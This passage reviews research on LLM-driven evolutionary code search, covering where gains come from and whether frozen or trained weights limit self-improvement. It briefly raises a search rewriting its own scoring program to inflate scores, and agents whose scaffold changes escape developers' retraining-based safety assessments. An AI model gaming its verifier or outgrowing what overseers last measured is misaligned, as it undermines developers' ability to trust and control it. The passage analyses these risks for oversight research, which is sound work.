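AlphaEvolve has also sped up some of the software Google uses to train its models. Any benefit to AlphaEvolve itself would have to come through a later generation of Gemini with different weights. Novikov and colleagues say that the gains from this have been moderate so far and that each cycle takes months.

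Much of the improvement between runs came from the people using the system. Georgiev and colleagues first asked AlphaEvolve to propose mathematical functions directly, with poor results. They then thought of having it evolve search routines, which became their standard method and produced many of their records. They report that they got better at writing prompts as they used AlphaEvolve more. They also chose the settings for each run themselves, and describe letting AlphaEvolve choose its own as an important future step towards autonomy.

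Setting up a problem took them only a few hours on average, but learning to do it well can take much longer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts working with AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and scoring rules would guide it to valid solutions.

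## Where the gains in evolutionary code search come from

When an evolutionary search beats a published record, the improvement could come from any of four sources. The search draws hundreds or thousands of samples from a model, and one of them may be good by luck. It also shows the model earlier programs and their scores, so later programs can build on them. A person has put the problem into a form that a program can search. The base model may also be good at improving code, or may already know much of the answer. Only the feedback from earlier programs could make gains compound within a run, so it matters how much of the improvement that feedback explains.

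### Nine problems at $20 each

Gideoni and colleagues, who found that majority voting did as well as evolved scaffolds, also tested evolutionary search on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. They compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods, spending $20 per problem on model calls for each method.

In independent sampling, the model gets the same prompt every time, and the software keeps the best program. In sequential sampling, the model writes a batch of 20 programs, and the software runs them. Each prompt for the next batch includes three programs, with their scores, chosen at random from those in the previous batch that ran without errors. After ten batches, the process starts again from scratch. This method gives the model feedback but doesn't select programs by score.

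All three methods used Gemini 2.5 models and prompts that contained little expert knowledge. The table also gives AlphaEvolve's published results, which used an unknown and probably much larger budget.

| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
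| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős' minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Largest to smallest distance, 16 points | Lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles, 11 points | Higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
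| Packing 26 circles | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Sequential sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems and tied with it on two, while independent sampling beat it on two and tied on two. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so a second run could have changed several of these results. The simple methods were cheaper to repeat, and Gideoni and colleagues used extra samples to estimate how often each would match or beat that one run. Averaged over the nine problems, the estimated chance was 73% for sequential sampling and 41% for independent sampling.

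The two simple methods used the same model and budget, so comparing the last two columns shows the effect of feedback. Seeing earlier programs improved the result on four problems, worsened it on two, and made no difference on three. ShinkaEvolve's more elaborate ways of choosing parents and models had no clear further benefit at this budget.

The kissing number is the main counterexample. Neither simple method got beyond 438 spheres, far short of AlphaEvolve's 593 and of the previous record. Gideoni and colleagues point out that a model's first answer to such a problem often lists the spheres directly rather than trying to extend a known arrangement. AlphaEvolve's larger budget and any expert knowledge in its prompts may each explain much of the gap. But AlphaEvolve did worse on kissing numbers when its developers removed evolution and used the same amount of computing, so feedback probably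 matters more on this problem than on most of the others.

Feedback was also essential in a test on ten data-science competitions, where each method had 24 hours per competition. The model's first programs almost never ran without errors, so Gideoni and colleagues had to let it debug each one for the simple methods to work. With debugging, sequential sampling matched or beat AIDE, a search system designed for such competitions, on six of the ten.

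### How the search space sets a ceiling

All four methods reached exactly 0.3521 on the uncertainty inequality because the task gave them little room to differ. They had to build a function with certain properties from four standard terms, which left only three coefficients to choose. Many programs can find the best values for three coefficients, so the identical scores are not evidence of a limit in the models.

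Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to allow eight terms instead of four, and rescaled the terms to keep the calculations numerically stable. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482. This improvement is about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's, though mathematicians using a different approach have announced a much lower value.

The ceiling at 0.3521 therefore came from how people had set up the problem, and it disappeared when they changed the setup. A search program could in principle change the setup itself, but Gideoni and colleagues know of no case where one has. Automating this safely would be hard, because the new scoring program has to measure the same mathematical quantity as the old one. A search that could freely rewrite its own scoring program could also raise its score by making the problem easier.

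Smaller pieces of human knowledge also changed the results. In circle packing, when Gideoni and colleagues gave the model a function that calculates the largest radii that fit once the circles' positions are chosen, independent sampling matched ShinkaEvolve's best packing. But a poor starting program can hurt. ShinkaEvolve found its best packing in all three runs that started from a nearly empty program, but in only one of three that started from a program that arranged the circles in rings. Adding a description of what good packings look like restored the success rate to three out of three.

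### Depth and breadth

A fixed number of model calls can pay for many attempts at the same step or for many successive steps. Xing, He and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*, measured how this choice affects a simple evolutionary search. In each generation, the model gets the best program so far and writes N variations on it. The depth T is the number of generations, and the breadth N is the number of programs in each. The total number of calls is

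C = T × N.

With T = 1, every program is a variation on the starting program, so the search is parallel sampling (best-of-N). With N = 1, the model revises a single program C times.

The experiment used small open models, four from the Qwen3 family and one from the Llama family, on three of AlphaEvolve's geometric problems: packing 26 circles, spacing 16 points as evenly as possible, and placing 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible (the Heilbronn problem). Xing and colleagues scaled the scores so that 1 equals AlphaEvolve's result, and ran each combination of depth and breadth ten times.

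With Qwen3-8B and 128 calls, the best combination beat best-of-N by 0.119 on circle packing and 0.102 on point spacing. With 512 calls, these advantages shrank to 0.009 and 0.016. Best-of-N had by then reached scores of 0.989 and 0.944, which left little room for improvement through evolution.

The advantage was larger where sampling left more room for improvement. On the Heilbronn problem, with 512 calls, Qwen3-8B averaged 0.339 with best-of-N and 0.672 with the best depth. Picking the best of about ten depths after seeing the results exaggerates such gains. Xing and colleagues allowed for this by shuffling the scores among the depths many times and picking the best depth each time. A gain this large appeared in only 0.2% of the shuffles.

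They also fitted a formula for the gap that remains between the average score V and the best published result:

log(1 − V) = β₀ + a log T + b log N + c log T log N.

The coefficients a and b describe how fast the gap shrinks as depth and breadth increase. If c is clearly negative, depth and breadth each help more when the other is larger. For Qwen3-8B on point spacing, the fitted values are β₀ = −0.590, a = −0.208, b = −0.290 and c = −0.106. With 512 calls, the formula gives a gap of 0.091 for one generation of 512 programs, 0.151 for 512 generations of one, and 0.041 for 16 generations of 32. The measured gap for one generation of 512 was only 0.056, so the formula exaggerates the advantage of the balanced search. On circle packing, c was close to zero and many combinations did about equally well. Xing and colleagues present the formula as a summary of their data and do not claim that it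 predicts results on other problems.

The formula describes saturation. For Qwen3-8B on circle packing with one program per generation, it gives a remaining gap of 0.25 after 10 generations, 0.16 after 20, 0.11 after 40 and 0.07 after 80. Each doubling of the number of calls removes about a third of the remaining gap, so each such reduction takes twice as many additional calls as the one before. The share of the remaining gap closed per generation also falls. If that share stayed constant, the gap would shrink exponentially and be negligible long before generation 80.

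### Why identical runs end so differently

Averages don't show how much a single run depends on luck. Xing and colleagues ran the same search ten times with Qwen3-8B, each with 512 generations of one program, and examined the code to see why some runs got stuck.

On circle packing, success depended on when the model first used SciPy, a common Python library that includes optimization routines. Programs that placed the circles in hand-coded rows never scored above about 0.89. In one run, the score jumped from 0.56 to 0.84 when the model called SciPy in generation 13, and it reached 0.998 by generation 24. In another run, 437 generations of hand-coded layouts reached only 0.82, and the score rose to 0.98 as soon as the model used SciPy.

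On point spacing, programs that called the same library, SciPy, from a generic starting arrangement tended to settle on poor solutions. One run adopted such a program in generation 8 with a score of 0.67, and none of the next 504 programs beat it. The best runs put five points on an inner circle and 11 on an outer one, which takes about 15 lines of code and scores 0.96.

These runs show how gains can build on one another and how they can stop. Once the model had a SciPy program for packing circles, a few refinements brought it close to the record. But the search keeps a new program only if it scores higher than the current best. This protects earlier gains, as in the calculation about checking each step, but it also stops the search from moving to a better approach whose first version scores lower.

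Running several searches is one way around this. Xing and colleagues divided 512 calls among ten parallel runs using bandit algorithms, which give more calls to runs that look promising but keep trying the others. With Qwen3-8B on the Heilbronn problem, a single run averaged 0.678, ten runs that received calls at random reached 0.715, and the best of three bandit algorithms reached 0.874. The last figure has a standard error of 0.17, so the size of the gain is very uncertain. Across eight combinations of model and problem, Xing and colleagues report an average improvement of 12.3% over the strongest of three existing evolutionary systems.

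Independent samples are therefore useful even in a search that depends on feedback, because each new run is another chance to start with a good approach. The variation between runs also makes published records hard to interpret. Xing and colleagues note that the results for most systems cover only the best run, often without the number of runs it took.

### What the edits change

A rising score doesn't show whether the model found a new algorithm or adjusted numbers in an old one. For *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026), Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues collected EvoTrace, a dataset of complete records from 121 runs of 100 steps each. The runs covered six mathematical problems and ten programming-contest problems, using five models and four evolutionary systems, including ShinkaEvolve. A language model labeled every edit with one or more of nine types.

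The most common type of edit was a change to numerical settings, but the types most likely to raise the score were rarer. The odds of an improvement were 3.6 times as high for edits that added or removed an outside library, 1.6 times for edits that made the program more efficient, and 1.5 times for edits that replaced a core part of the algorithm. The figure for libraries is the least reliable, because it is based on 104 edits and the model's labels for this type agreed poorly with a person's. Changes to settings were about 1.3 times as common among the edits that set a new best score as among all edits.

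In a typical run, about 30% of the lines of code that the models added restored lines that an earlier edit had deleted. In one run, the model changed a setting from 0.99992 to 0.99988, restored the old value a few steps later, then deleted and restored it again. The share of restored lines grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs.

This suggests that the searches waste effort on ideas they have already dropped, but the figure probably overstates the waste. Deleted lines accumulate during a run, so a new line becomes more likely to match one by chance. Restoring a line can also be the right decision once the code around it has changed. Pelleriti and colleagues describe the restored lines as exact copies, but according to their detailed account, the count also includes changes to comments or spacing and lines that differ only in their numbers.

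Pelleriti and colleagues tested whether 36 breakthroughs were lucky accidents by sending the model each one's prompt ten more times. The new programs nearly always ran but almost never matched the original exactly, and the typical one reached 76% of the original's score. A good prompt therefore leads fairly reliably to a decent program. This doesn't mean that 76% of the improvement was repeatable, because the prompt already contained a parent program. In one example, the replays reached 96% of the original's score by producing something like the parent.

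### How much is parameter tuning

Bayesian optimization, an older method, can adjust numerical settings without a language model. It tests some settings, estimates from the results which others look promising, and tests those next. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from the middle of their runs and had a model identify up to eight adjustable numbers in each. They then used Bayesian optimization to search for better values, with 24 tests per program, and left the rest of the code unchanged.

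Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs. It matched or beat the best score from the whole evolutionary run for 13 of the 15 programs where the two were compared. In one Heilbronn run, evolution reached a score of 0.521 after 100 steps, while tuning a program from the middle of the run gave 0.886.

In these mathematical problems, tuning could therefore have achieved much of what evolution achieved late in a run, with less compute. The tuned programs still got their structure from earlier generations, so the result does not show that tuning could replace the whole search. It suggests stopping the model once it has found a good structure and using a conventional optimizer to tune the numbers. AlphaEvolve's evolved search routines divide the work similarly.

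### Scores that do not carry over

In the mathematical problems, a better verified construction is an improvement even if the program that found it is useless elsewhere. But in the contest problems, a program has to work on unseen cases. Pelleriti and colleagues retested the programs behind 30 contest results on the contests' private cases. Judging by their counts for each system, the private score fell in nine of the 30 even though the public score had risen. In another nine, both scores rose.

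Most of the declines were small, but three were between about 490 and 2,000 points on the contest site's rating scale. On one problem, the evolutionary system OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points on the private cases while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610, although both systems' public scores rose. The private gains show that evolution can find programs that work on new cases, but a public score is poor evidence that a program does.

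### What the base model contributes

Larger models usually write better programs, but each call takes more computation. When Xing and colleagues compared models at equal computation instead of an equal number of calls, Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights did about equally well on point spacing, as did the 8- and 14-billion-weight models on circle packing. Within this range, more calls to a smaller model could make up for its weaker programs.

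This stops working below a certain level of skill, because the search can keep and refine good programs only after the model has written them. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 1.7 billion weights, gained nothing measurable from evolution on circle packing or point spacing, and only 0.028 on a prompt-improvement task. Llama-3.1-8B has about as many weights as Qwen3-8B, but on the Heilbronn problem evolution raised its average only from 0.047 to 0.253, and even the best bandit algorithm brought it only to 0.439.

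A model that gives good first answers may be mediocre at improving them. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models through the same evolutionary loop on eight tasks, including planning routes, writing prompts, finding equations that fit data, and writing rules for packing items into bins. Each run had 30 generations of ten candidates. Models with better first answers generally finished higher, but some that started about equal finished with very different results.

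A better predictor was how often a model's new candidate beat the candidates it was based on. The quality of the first answers and the size of the changes accounted for 20% of the variation in final scores, and adding this refinement rate raised that to 37%. With the refinement rate included, the quality of the first answers no longer had a statistically significant effect. Some of this is true almost by definition, since a search that improves its candidates more often will tend to reach a higher final score.

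Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of refinement directly, by pairing models that had similar first answers but different refinement rates. As the worse refiner wrote a larger share of the candidates, final scores fell steadily on route planning and bin packing, and less consistently on prompt writing. Swapping the model may have changed other things too, but the result supports the idea that refining is partly a separate skill from producing good first answers.

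Some cheaper models were good at improving candidates. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model made large gains at moderate cost, while some models with better first answers gained less for the money. DeepSeek-V3 had the best candidates in the first generation but did not make the largest gains afterwards. The successful models mostly made small changes to good candidates. Producing very different candidates helped only when the search as a whole stayed close to the good ones. The study used older models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so its rankings may not apply to current ones.

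*CodeEvolve* also found no single best model. The open model Qwen3-Coder-30B did better than a combination of Gemini 2.5 models at packing circles into a square, but the Gemini models did better at packing them into a rectangle. These comparisons use the best solutions found, so luck may account for some of the differences.

### Progress beyond sampling, and the plateaus

The clearest evidence that evolutionary search can outperform independent sampling is that it doubled Qwen3-8B's score on the Heilbronn problem, in a comparison of ten runs of each kind with the same model, prompt template and number of calls. Sequential sampling also beat independent sampling on four of the nine problems, which is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. AlphaEvolve's 593 spheres is the more impressive result, but its budget is unknown, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the search.

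There is also good evidence that gains within a single run soon diminish. Zhang and colleagues found that new best scores came mostly in the early generations. In EvoTrace, a typical run on the contest problems reached its best score about halfway through. On the mathematical problems this took about three quarters of the run, but the final program was typically only six edits away from the starting one. Most of the other steps produced programs that did not contribute to the final result.

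Many of these plateaus came from the search rather than the frozen model. The same models got past them when people widened the search space, used a conventional optimizer for the tuning, or spread the model calls over several runs. However, none of these studies gives evidence of compounding. The models started from better programs as a run went on, but their skill at improving programs stayed the same.

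## Frozen weights compared with weights that change

If frozen weights limit an agent, the same search should go further once the weights can change. Several groups have tested this by training a model while it searches for solutions to the kind of problem AlphaEvolve worked on. Their results are hard to interpret because training both changes the model and carries lessons from earlier attempts into later ones, and a scaffold can do the second without changing the weights. So when a trained model beats a frozen one, either the weights were the limit or the frozen model's scaffold passed on too little of what the search had found.

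### Training during the search

These systems use reinforcement learning. The model writes a batch of programs, the verifier scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the model slightly more likely to write programs like the best ones. The adjusted model then writes the next batch.

In *ThetaEvolve*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) built an evolutionary search that can run with the model's weights either frozen or changing. In each step, the software draws 32 programs from a database, the model writes 16 variations on each, and the software adds the 512 new programs to the database. The table shows average scores over three runs with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights.

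| Problem | Better | Trained, 65 steps | Frozen, 65 steps | Frozen, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles | Higher | 2.63598 | 2.63542 | 2.63595 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.9444 | 0.9411 | 0.9418 |
| Third autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.5210 | 1.5498 | 1.5491 |
| 29×29 matrix with the largest determinant | Higher | 0.5696 | 0.5500 | 0.5515 |

The trained model finished ahead on all four problems. Running the frozen model for 35 more steps nearly closed the gap on circle packing, but improved its score on the third autocorrelation inequality by only 0.0007, leaving it 0.028 behind. At that rate, it would have needed about 1,400 more steps to catch up, even if its gains had stopped shrinking.

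With a model of 1.5 billion weights, the frozen runs had three times as many steps as the trained runs but still did worse on circle packing (2.10 against 2.35) and on the third inequality (1.677 against 1.641, where lower is better). On the matrix problem, the frozen runs had a slightly better average (0.492 against 0.481), but the best single run was a trained one.

Wang and colleagues then took the small model's weights from step 150 of the best circle-packing run, froze them, and used them in the same search. This model improved its programs faster than the original model and reached a better score. It also did better on average on problems it had not trained on, often matching runs that had trained on those problems. The scaffold was the same, so the new weights had made the model better at improving programs. Compounding requires this kind of improvement, although the experiment covered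 only one round with a small model.

The model had learned more than the format of a valid edit. When Wang and colleagues rewarded it only for correctly formatted edits, it did no better than the frozen model. Training with every attempt starting from the first program produced worse results than a search with frozen weights that could build on its own earlier programs.

### Training for one exceptional result

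Ordinary reinforcement learning raises a model's average score, but a search for a record needs only one excellent solution. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program whose record running time is 2,000 microseconds. Reducing that to 1,900 might require a breakthrough, yet the faster program would earn almost the same reward.

Their system, TTT-Discover, therefore maximises

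J = log(average of e^(βR)),

where R is an attempt's reward and β determines how strongly the best attempts dominate. Suppose three attempts earn rewards of 1, 2 and 3. With β = 2, the best one gets 87% of the weight in the training step and the worst gets less than 2%. The system adjusts β as it goes, because a value that works early in a run can be too small later, when the remaining improvements are tiny.

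A second rule picks the earlier solution that each attempt starts from. It favours solutions that have led to high scores, but still picks some that the search has rarely tried. Each run has 50 steps of 512 attempts, all on a single problem, and costs about $500 with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

The clearest comparison with frozen weights comes from a contest to write fast code for a matrix operation on a graphics processor. Yuksekgonul and colleagues switched training and reuse of earlier solutions on and off, with the same number of attempts each time. The table gives the best program's running time in microseconds. The best human entry took 1,371 microseconds.

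| Weights | Each attempt starts from scratch | Attempts start from earlier solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Trained for the average reward | 5,329 | 1,986 |
| Trained for the best reward | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Training achieved almost nothing when each attempt started from scratch. Reusing earlier solutions cut the frozen model's time by 61%, and adding training for the best reward cut it by a further 42%. Training and reuse therefore helped much more together than their separate effects would suggest. Only the combination produced a program faster than the best human entry, while the frozen model stopped improving well short of it.

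This is the strongest evidence in these studies that frozen weights limited a search, but the table reports only one run of each version, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might have improved the weaker versions. The same number of attempts also doesn't mean the same amount of computing, because training uses extra.

The mathematical results are less clear. On Erdős' minimum overlap problem, where lower is better, the best of 25,600 independent attempts with the frozen gpt-oss-120b scored 0.380906, which beat AlphaEvolve's 0.380924. Training lowered the model's score to 0.380876. On the second autocorrelation inequality, training raised the score from 0.9344 to 0.9591, but AlphaEvolve had reached 0.9610 with frozen Gemini models.

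### Notes in place of training

In these experiments, the frozen models could build on earlier programs but kept no general lessons from them. In *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether written notes could replace the training. They kept the search procedures of ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover, removed the weight updates, and gave the frozen model two sets of notes.

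The first set of notes holds practical advice, such as how to avoid a mistake that made earlier programs fail. The second holds strategies. When a new program beats its parent, the model compares the two, describes the idea behind the improvement and files it with similar ideas. Before the next attempt, the model looks for a strategy that suits the program it is about to change and writes instructions for applying it. The model follows such instructions for half of the new programs and uses only the practical advice for the other half, so the search can still find ideas that are not in the notes.

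The first six rows of the table use TTT-Discover's search procedure, and the last three use ThetaEvolve's.

| Problem | Model | Better | Trained | Frozen | Frozen with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap | Qwen3-8B | Lower | 0.380932 | 0.380957 | 0.380927 |
| First autocorrelation | Qwen3-8B | Lower | 1.50525 | 1.50524 | 1.50433 |
| Second autocorrelation | Qwen3-8B | Higher | 0.9472 | 0.9448 | 0.9492 |
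| Erdős' minimum overlap | gpt-oss-120b | Lower | 0.380876 | 0.380945 | 0.380862 |
| First autocorrelation | gpt-oss-120b | Lower | 1.50287 | 1.50597 | 1.50275 |
| Second autocorrelation | gpt-oss-120b | Higher | 0.9591 | 0.9537 | 0.9608 |
| Second autocorrelation | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Higher | 0.9469 | 0.9474 | 0.9481 |
| Third autocorrelation | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Lower | 1.4930 | 1.5193 | 1.4642 |
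| Largest determinant | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Higher | 0.5764 | 0.5711 | 0.5799 |

Training beat the plain frozen search in seven of the nine comparisons, but the frozen search with notes beat training in all nine. According to Liu and colleagues, training also took about six times as much computation. If these results hold up, the weights were not what limited the frozen models on these problems, since a better scaffold improved results more than training did.

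However, the margins are small, and Liu and colleagues copied the trained scores from the original papers rather than rerunning the experiments. Scores can shift between experiments by as much as the differences in the table. On the second autocorrelation inequality, for example, Liu and colleagues' frozen search scored 0.9474, while the best of Wang and colleagues' three frozen runs scored 0.9434. That gap is larger than the one by which Wang and colleagues' best trained run beat their best frozen run. The comparison also left out the GPU contest, where training had helped most, and none of its three versions combined notes with training.

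GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues introduced in 2025, is an earlier method that challenged reinforcement learning while keeping the model's weights frozen. A model reads records of an agent's attempts, describes what went wrong and rewrites the agent's prompts, and the system keeps a varied set of the best prompts. The first version of the paper compared GEPA with reinforcement learning on four tasks: answering questions that combine several facts, checking claims, following precise instructions, and using an outside model without revealing private information. GEPA scored about 10 points higher on average, and up to about 20, with as few as 1/35 as many attempts.

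One reason may be that a score reduces a whole attempt to one number, whereas a written record can show which step failed and why. A model that reads the record may learn from a single failure, while reinforcement learning needs many attempts to find out which choices affect the score. GEPA's result therefore concerns how quickly an agent learns from a limited number of attempts, and does not show that training would still be behind after many more.

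The advantage of changing the scaffold also depends on the model. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite a system in which the model designs its own improvement process as it works. With a strong model, this system beat methods that evolve prompts through reflection, as GEPA does, but it lost to them with a medium-strength model.

### What training costs, and where its gains shrink

Budgets differ so much that a comparison can favour either frozen or changing weights. Xing and colleagues note that reported runs range from about 150 model calls for ShinkaEvolve to 204,800 programs for ThetaEvolve. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *PACEvolve++* that a single training step with 512 attempts can exceed the whole budget of an efficient frozen search. Such large batches are also impractical when a verifier needs minutes or hours per program.

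Yan and colleagues train only part of the system. A small advisor model proposes ideas, judges whether they are new and picks one to try. A stronger frozen model then writes the code. Small models often implement complicated ideas incorrectly, so if the advisor also wrote the code, its scores would partly reflect coding errors rather than the quality of its ideas. The researchers report better results than the leading evolutionary search with frontier models on three tasks: spreading work evenly across the parts of a large model, recommending items to users, and predicting how well altered proteins function.

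Changing the weights does not prevent gains from shrinking. Early in a search, the programs differ a great deal, and their scores help identify promising directions. Later, most are slight variations on one strong program, and their scores may differ by no more than measurement noise. Yan and colleagues found that common training methods can then turn tiny differences into large changes to the weights and become unstable. Their own method at first rewards an attempt for beating the average of its batch, and later for improving on the best results so far.

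### Repeated training on a model's own output

If changing the weights were enough for gains to compound, a model might improve just by repeatedly training on its own output. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested a related question, whether this process strengthens a model's tendencies. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.

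The researchers first trained a model on examples of one of seven traits, such as flattery, superstitious optimism or contempt for people. The model then generated new text, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on that text, and the cycle repeated. Another model rated the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplification if, in the fourth cycle or later, the rating was at least 15 points higher than the first trained model's.

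Most traits stayed about the same or faded. When the models trained on free-form documents, only 12 of 270 trials showed amplification. Small changes could prevent amplification. In one setting that used chat replies, superstitious optimism grew with 24 starting examples but nearly disappeared by the sixth cycle with 26. With enough data, a trait could persist for 20 cycles without growing. When traits grew, the text usually got worse, and one model ended up replying with little except lucky emojis.

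A different training method did amplify traits reliably. Each cycle trained the model to prefer its latest replies to those of the original model, and the next cycle started from the changed weights. Each cycle therefore moved the model further in the same direction. When every cycle started from a fresh copy of the original model, the amplification mostly disappeared.

Roe and colleagues measured traits rather than skills, so their results don't rule out compounding gains in ability. Their experiment also had no verifier to pick out the better replies, which makes it very different from ThetaEvolve. It does show that repeated weight changes don't necessarily build on each other, even when each cycle trains on the previous cycle's output.

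Testing each change does not guarantee that gains compound either. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents*, a model with 27 billion weights does household tasks in a text simulation and then looks for faults in its own record. In one of four sessions, it found that about a third of its practice steps were wasted because its replies reached the length limit before it had chosen an action. It altered one part of its weights to make such replies rarer, tested the result and kept the change. Its completion rate on held-out tasks rose from 41.6% to 45.2%. It found no change worth keeping in the other three sessions. A scaffold might have reduced the same fault, for example by allowing longer replies.

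### How a frozen model can help train its successor

A frozen model can also produce training data for a later model. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Fine-Tuning*, ran evolutionary searches on 371 tasks with a frozen Qwen model of 397 billion weights. They kept about 157,000 records of one program being turned into another and used them to train models with 2 to 9 billion weights. On 22 held-out tasks, the trained models did 10.2% better on average than the same models without this training.

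Training helped only when the verifier's scores were used to select the data. About 39% of the recorded edits had raised the score, and training Qwen3-8B on those alone improved its result on the minimum overlap problem from 0.4036 to 0.3812, where lower is better. When the training data also included edits that had left the score unchanged or lowered it, the result was 0.4921, worse than without this training.

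Increasing the number of training tasks from 15 to 355 also raised held-out performance by 14.1%. Lee and colleagues found a way to keep skills that would otherwise be lost when a search ends. But the teacher had at least 44 times as many weights as its students. The experiment shows that a strong model's searches can teach weaker models, but not whether they could produce a successor stronger than the teacher.

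A frozen model can also make its successor cheaper to train. Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve's faster matrix-multiplication program, which ran 23% faster than the old one, cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These two figures imply that the program accounted for only about 5% of training time:

0.01 / (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 0.053.

Even if the program had taken no time, training would have been only about 5% shorter, so larger savings have to come from other parts of the process.

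A 1% saving lets a developer do about 1.01 times as much training in the same time. If a developer's computing power doubled every six months, that growth would provide the same gain in less than three days. If every new generation of the model found another 1% saving, and the whole development cycle got 1% shorter each time, the cycle would be half as long after 69 generations. Those generations would take 25 years if the first cycle took six months. With a 10% saving per generation, halving the cycle would take seven generations and less than three years.

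This calculation understates the loop's strength because it ignores savings from other discoveries and any gain in the successor's ability to find further savings. It also overstates the loop's strength in other ways, because it assumes that each generation finds as large a saving as the last, although the easiest ones probably come first, and that testing, data collection and human decisions speed up along with training.

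Models now do much more of this work than AlphaEvolve did. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Engineers increasingly set the goal and leave the method to the model. But the share of code a model writes is a poor measure of how much it speeds up development of the next model, because the code may be routine and the slowest part of development may be something else, such as waiting for a training run to finish.

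### What a check for retraining misses

Rules about AI self-improvement often depend on whether a developer has retrained the model. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that this check is incomplete for coding agents. It would detect training during a search, as in TTT-Discover, and an agent that edits its own weights, but it would miss an agent that writes itself new tools, tests or notes, because the weights stay the same.

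Whether a check for retraining would detect an improvement has little to do with the improvement's size. It would detect the household agent's retraining, which gained 3.6 points from its one successful edit. It would not detect the searches with frozen weights that used notes to beat training, or the change of scaffold that raised GPT-6 Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 from 62.7% to 99.9%.

According to Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, developers' safety frameworks already include testing models with good scaffolds, but developers time new assessments around training. If an agent rewrites its scaffold between two assessments, nobody examines the new combination of model and scaffold until the second. Frozen weights imply at most that gains have a limit, and don't ensure that the agent's abilities will stay near the level the developer last measured.

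The researchers propose that auditors also track whether the agent can make changes it couldn't make before. This would produce false alarms, since a wider range of possible changes is necessary for continued gains but does not guarantee them. It would also be hard to apply, because some agents change their notes every few minutes and a developer can't repeat a full safety assessment each time. Auditors would need a way to tell routine changes from those that matter.

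Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose, but have not run, an experiment that gives one fixed model a series of increasingly rich scaffolds. If tools that persist between rounds raised pass@k at the same k, developers would have reason to reassess an agent when it gains such tools, even without retraining. If pass@k stayed flat in an experiment large enough to detect a real difference, developers could more easily defend timing assessments around training.

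Liu and colleagues' comparison used part of this design, adding notes to a search while the model stayed fixed. But they measured the best score on each problem, which doesn't show whether the agent could solve a wider range of tasks or whether its gains shrank more slowly from round to round.
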